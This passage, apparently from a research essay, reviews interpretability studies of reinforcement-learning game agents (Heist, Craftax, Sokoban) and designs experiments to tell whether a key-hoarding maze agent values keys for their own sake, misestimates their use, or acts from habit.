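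The critic can still provide evidence about the key collector. If its estimate stays the same when an extra key appears in the inventory, but rises when that key could open another chest, then the layers it shares with the actor probably distinguish useful keys from surplus ones. The actor would then be fetching surplus keys despite having access to information that they were useless. This would come close to supplying the missing premise in the argument that the agent came to value keys for their own sake, although the actor might not use the information. Langosco and colleagues published the critic's estimates for CoinRun but not for the key collector.

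### A Heist agent that prefers its keys in order

Neither the agent's behaviour nor its critic is enough to tell the explanations apart, so researchers have to examine how the actor computes its moves. They have done this with several agents that resemble the key collector in some respects.

One agent plays the original version of Heist, where it always has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem. Its network is a simplified version of the key collector's, with five convolutional layers instead of 15. The agent also learned with PPO, over about 800 million steps, and mastered the game.

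The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where each arm held one of the keys or the gem. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but in about 93 per cent of trials it took the blue key first. This is a form of devaluation test, because a key is useless when there are no locks. An estimate that accounted for the lack of locks would have sent the agent to the gem. The result fits a goal, a habit or an estimate that ignores whether there are locks.

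The researchers could also change the agent's target. When they added 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer, the agent went for the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key in 52 per cent. In another test, they set the activations to zero in the regions of the layer that corresponded to three of the arms, and the agent always went to the remaining arm, whatever objects the other three contained.

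Simple classifiers predicted the agent's current target from a middle layer with 99.3 per cent accuracy. They were less accurate at predicting the direction of its next move, peaking at 67.3 per cent in a later layer. The network therefore seems to select a target before it computes how to get there. This is evidence against the simplest kind of habit, in which the image of a key leads directly to a move. But the target appears to depend on how far the game has progressed. Activity in the layer rose each time the agent collected an object, and raising it artificially made the agent skip ahead to a later key. So an agent can navigate flexibly while following a fixed routine.

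The Heist agent and the key collector have similar games and algorithms, so the key collector plausibly also separates target from route. The other findings may not apply to it, because the Heist agent needed every key in training and learned a set order, while the key collector's keys were interchangeable. Most of the measurements also come from a single stage of one training run, and the added numbers can push the network into states that don't occur in normal play.

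### A Craftax agent with separate reflexes

Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Many items are useful for getting others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. A researcher trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters on Craftax for a billion steps, hoping to find a goal inside the network and replace it.

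The first attempt failed. Classifiers could predict from the network's activity what the agent would gather, craft or achieve next, but classifiers given only the game state did equally well. The next step is often obvious from what the agent has and what is nearby. Adding the patterns found by the first classifiers to the network's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The second attempt changed the network's parameters. The researcher trained copies of the network for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as one for killing cows or one for making torches, then copied the parameters that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 parameters, at most 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to do the new task as well as the retrained copy. When given the parameters for two tasks, the agent mostly pursued both.

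The researcher thought the network had reflexes tied to particular goals, which could be strengthened separately, but no general ability to reason about distant goals. The evidence that it lacks this general ability is weaker, since the classifiers could only find information stored in a simple form.

Craftax rewards the agent for obtaining many of these items the first time, so they are ends as well as means, and the study did not test whether the agent hoarded them. Its method could still be used on an agent that hoards keys. Researchers could retrain the agent to ignore surplus keys, then copy the parameters that changed most into the original agent. If copying a small set of them stopped the hoarding in every type of maze, a single preference or estimate would be a better explanation than many local habits.

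### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

A wrong estimate requires a prediction, and the key collector's designers did not build in a way to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can learn to plan without one. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

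The researchers trained classifiers on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the puzzle. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes abandoned one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

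To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then added patterns to the network that represented taking the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent walked the long way | Agent pushed the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
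| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random patterns of similar size succeeded in at most about a third of levels.

Unlike the key collector's network, this agent's network has a memory and processes each image three times. But Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban network without memory, which seemed to refine its plan from one layer to the next. In two of four example levels, it had a successful plan by the tenth layer. The key collector's architecture therefore doesn't rule out planning. However, its mazes required much less planning than Sokoban, since going to the nearest key usually worked.

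The researchers also looked briefly at Mini PacMan, where eating a pill lets the agent eat the ghosts chasing it for the next 20 turns. The agent often seemed to plan a path to a pill, or to a ghost it could eat. A pill resembles a shield in that it makes pursuers harmless, but eating one also earns 2 points. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they did not test pills without ghosts.

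A planned route to a key would show only that the agent is heading for it, but the steps planned after the key could help tell the explanations apart. If the plan continues to a chest that the agent will never get to open, the better explanation is that the agent wrongly expects to open it. If the network predicts that no more chests will open and the agent still plans a route to the key, the agent seems to value the key as an end in itself.

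### A design for a keys agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the key game is a good starting point because it has a clear rule for when the game ends, and the network's input separates held keys from keys in the maze. Researchers could train ten agents on chest-rich mazes and ten on key-rich ones, which would take about an hour per agent. The agents trained on key-rich mazes would show how a competent chest opener behaves, and Barnett's two hand-coded agents would show the extremes of behavior.

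The main test would use junction levels with a single chest. The agent starts with one key, the chest is 10 or 40 steps away along a winding corridor, and a spare key lies between 2 and 14 squares up a side corridor. Seven key distances, two chest distances and 100 layouts of each combination make 1,400 levels. Each level lasts at most 128 steps, so testing an agent takes under 180,000 steps, compared with the 400 million used in training.

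In another set of levels, the agent would start without a key and need the one in the side corridor. An agent that fails these levels can't navigate such mazes, so its other results are weak evidence of what it values. Other levels would contain a walled-off key, or two equally short routes to the chest with a spare key on one of them.

The researchers would then train a classifier to predict from the network's activations how many more chests the agent will open. The training images should come from both kinds of maze, because in chest-rich mazes the number of chests the agent will open nearly matches the number of keys, and a classifier trained only on those mazes might just count keys. If the classifier does better than one given only the maze, the researchers can use the pattern it found to lower the network's prediction, with random patterns of the same size as a control. An agent that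 fetches keys because it expects them to open chests should then fetch fewer.

The final step would be to retrain one copy of each hoarding agent on mazes with many keys and another on mazes with many chests, then repeat the equal-route test in mazes with unfamiliar colours.

| Measurement | Keys as an end | Wrong estimate | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest detour when the chest moves from 10 to 40 steps away | Stays about the same | Grows about fourfold | No clear limit |
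| Walled-off key | Ignores it | Ignores it | Often approaches it |
| Lowering the predicted number of chests | Little effect on surplus keys | Fewer surplus keys | Little effect on surplus keys |
| Equal routes after retraining on key-rich mazes | Prefers the route with the key | No preference | Prefers the route with the key |

A goal would best explain an agent that has a steady limit on its detours, ignores walled-off keys and keeps fetching surplus keys when its prediction falls. A wrong estimate would be more likely if the limit changed with the chest and the agent responded strongly to the lowered prediction. A habit would be more likely if the agent approached walled-off keys and entered corridors of any length. The researchers should report each of the ten agents separately, because agents with the same training may hoard for different reasons, and their averaged results could fit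 an explanation that is true of none of them.
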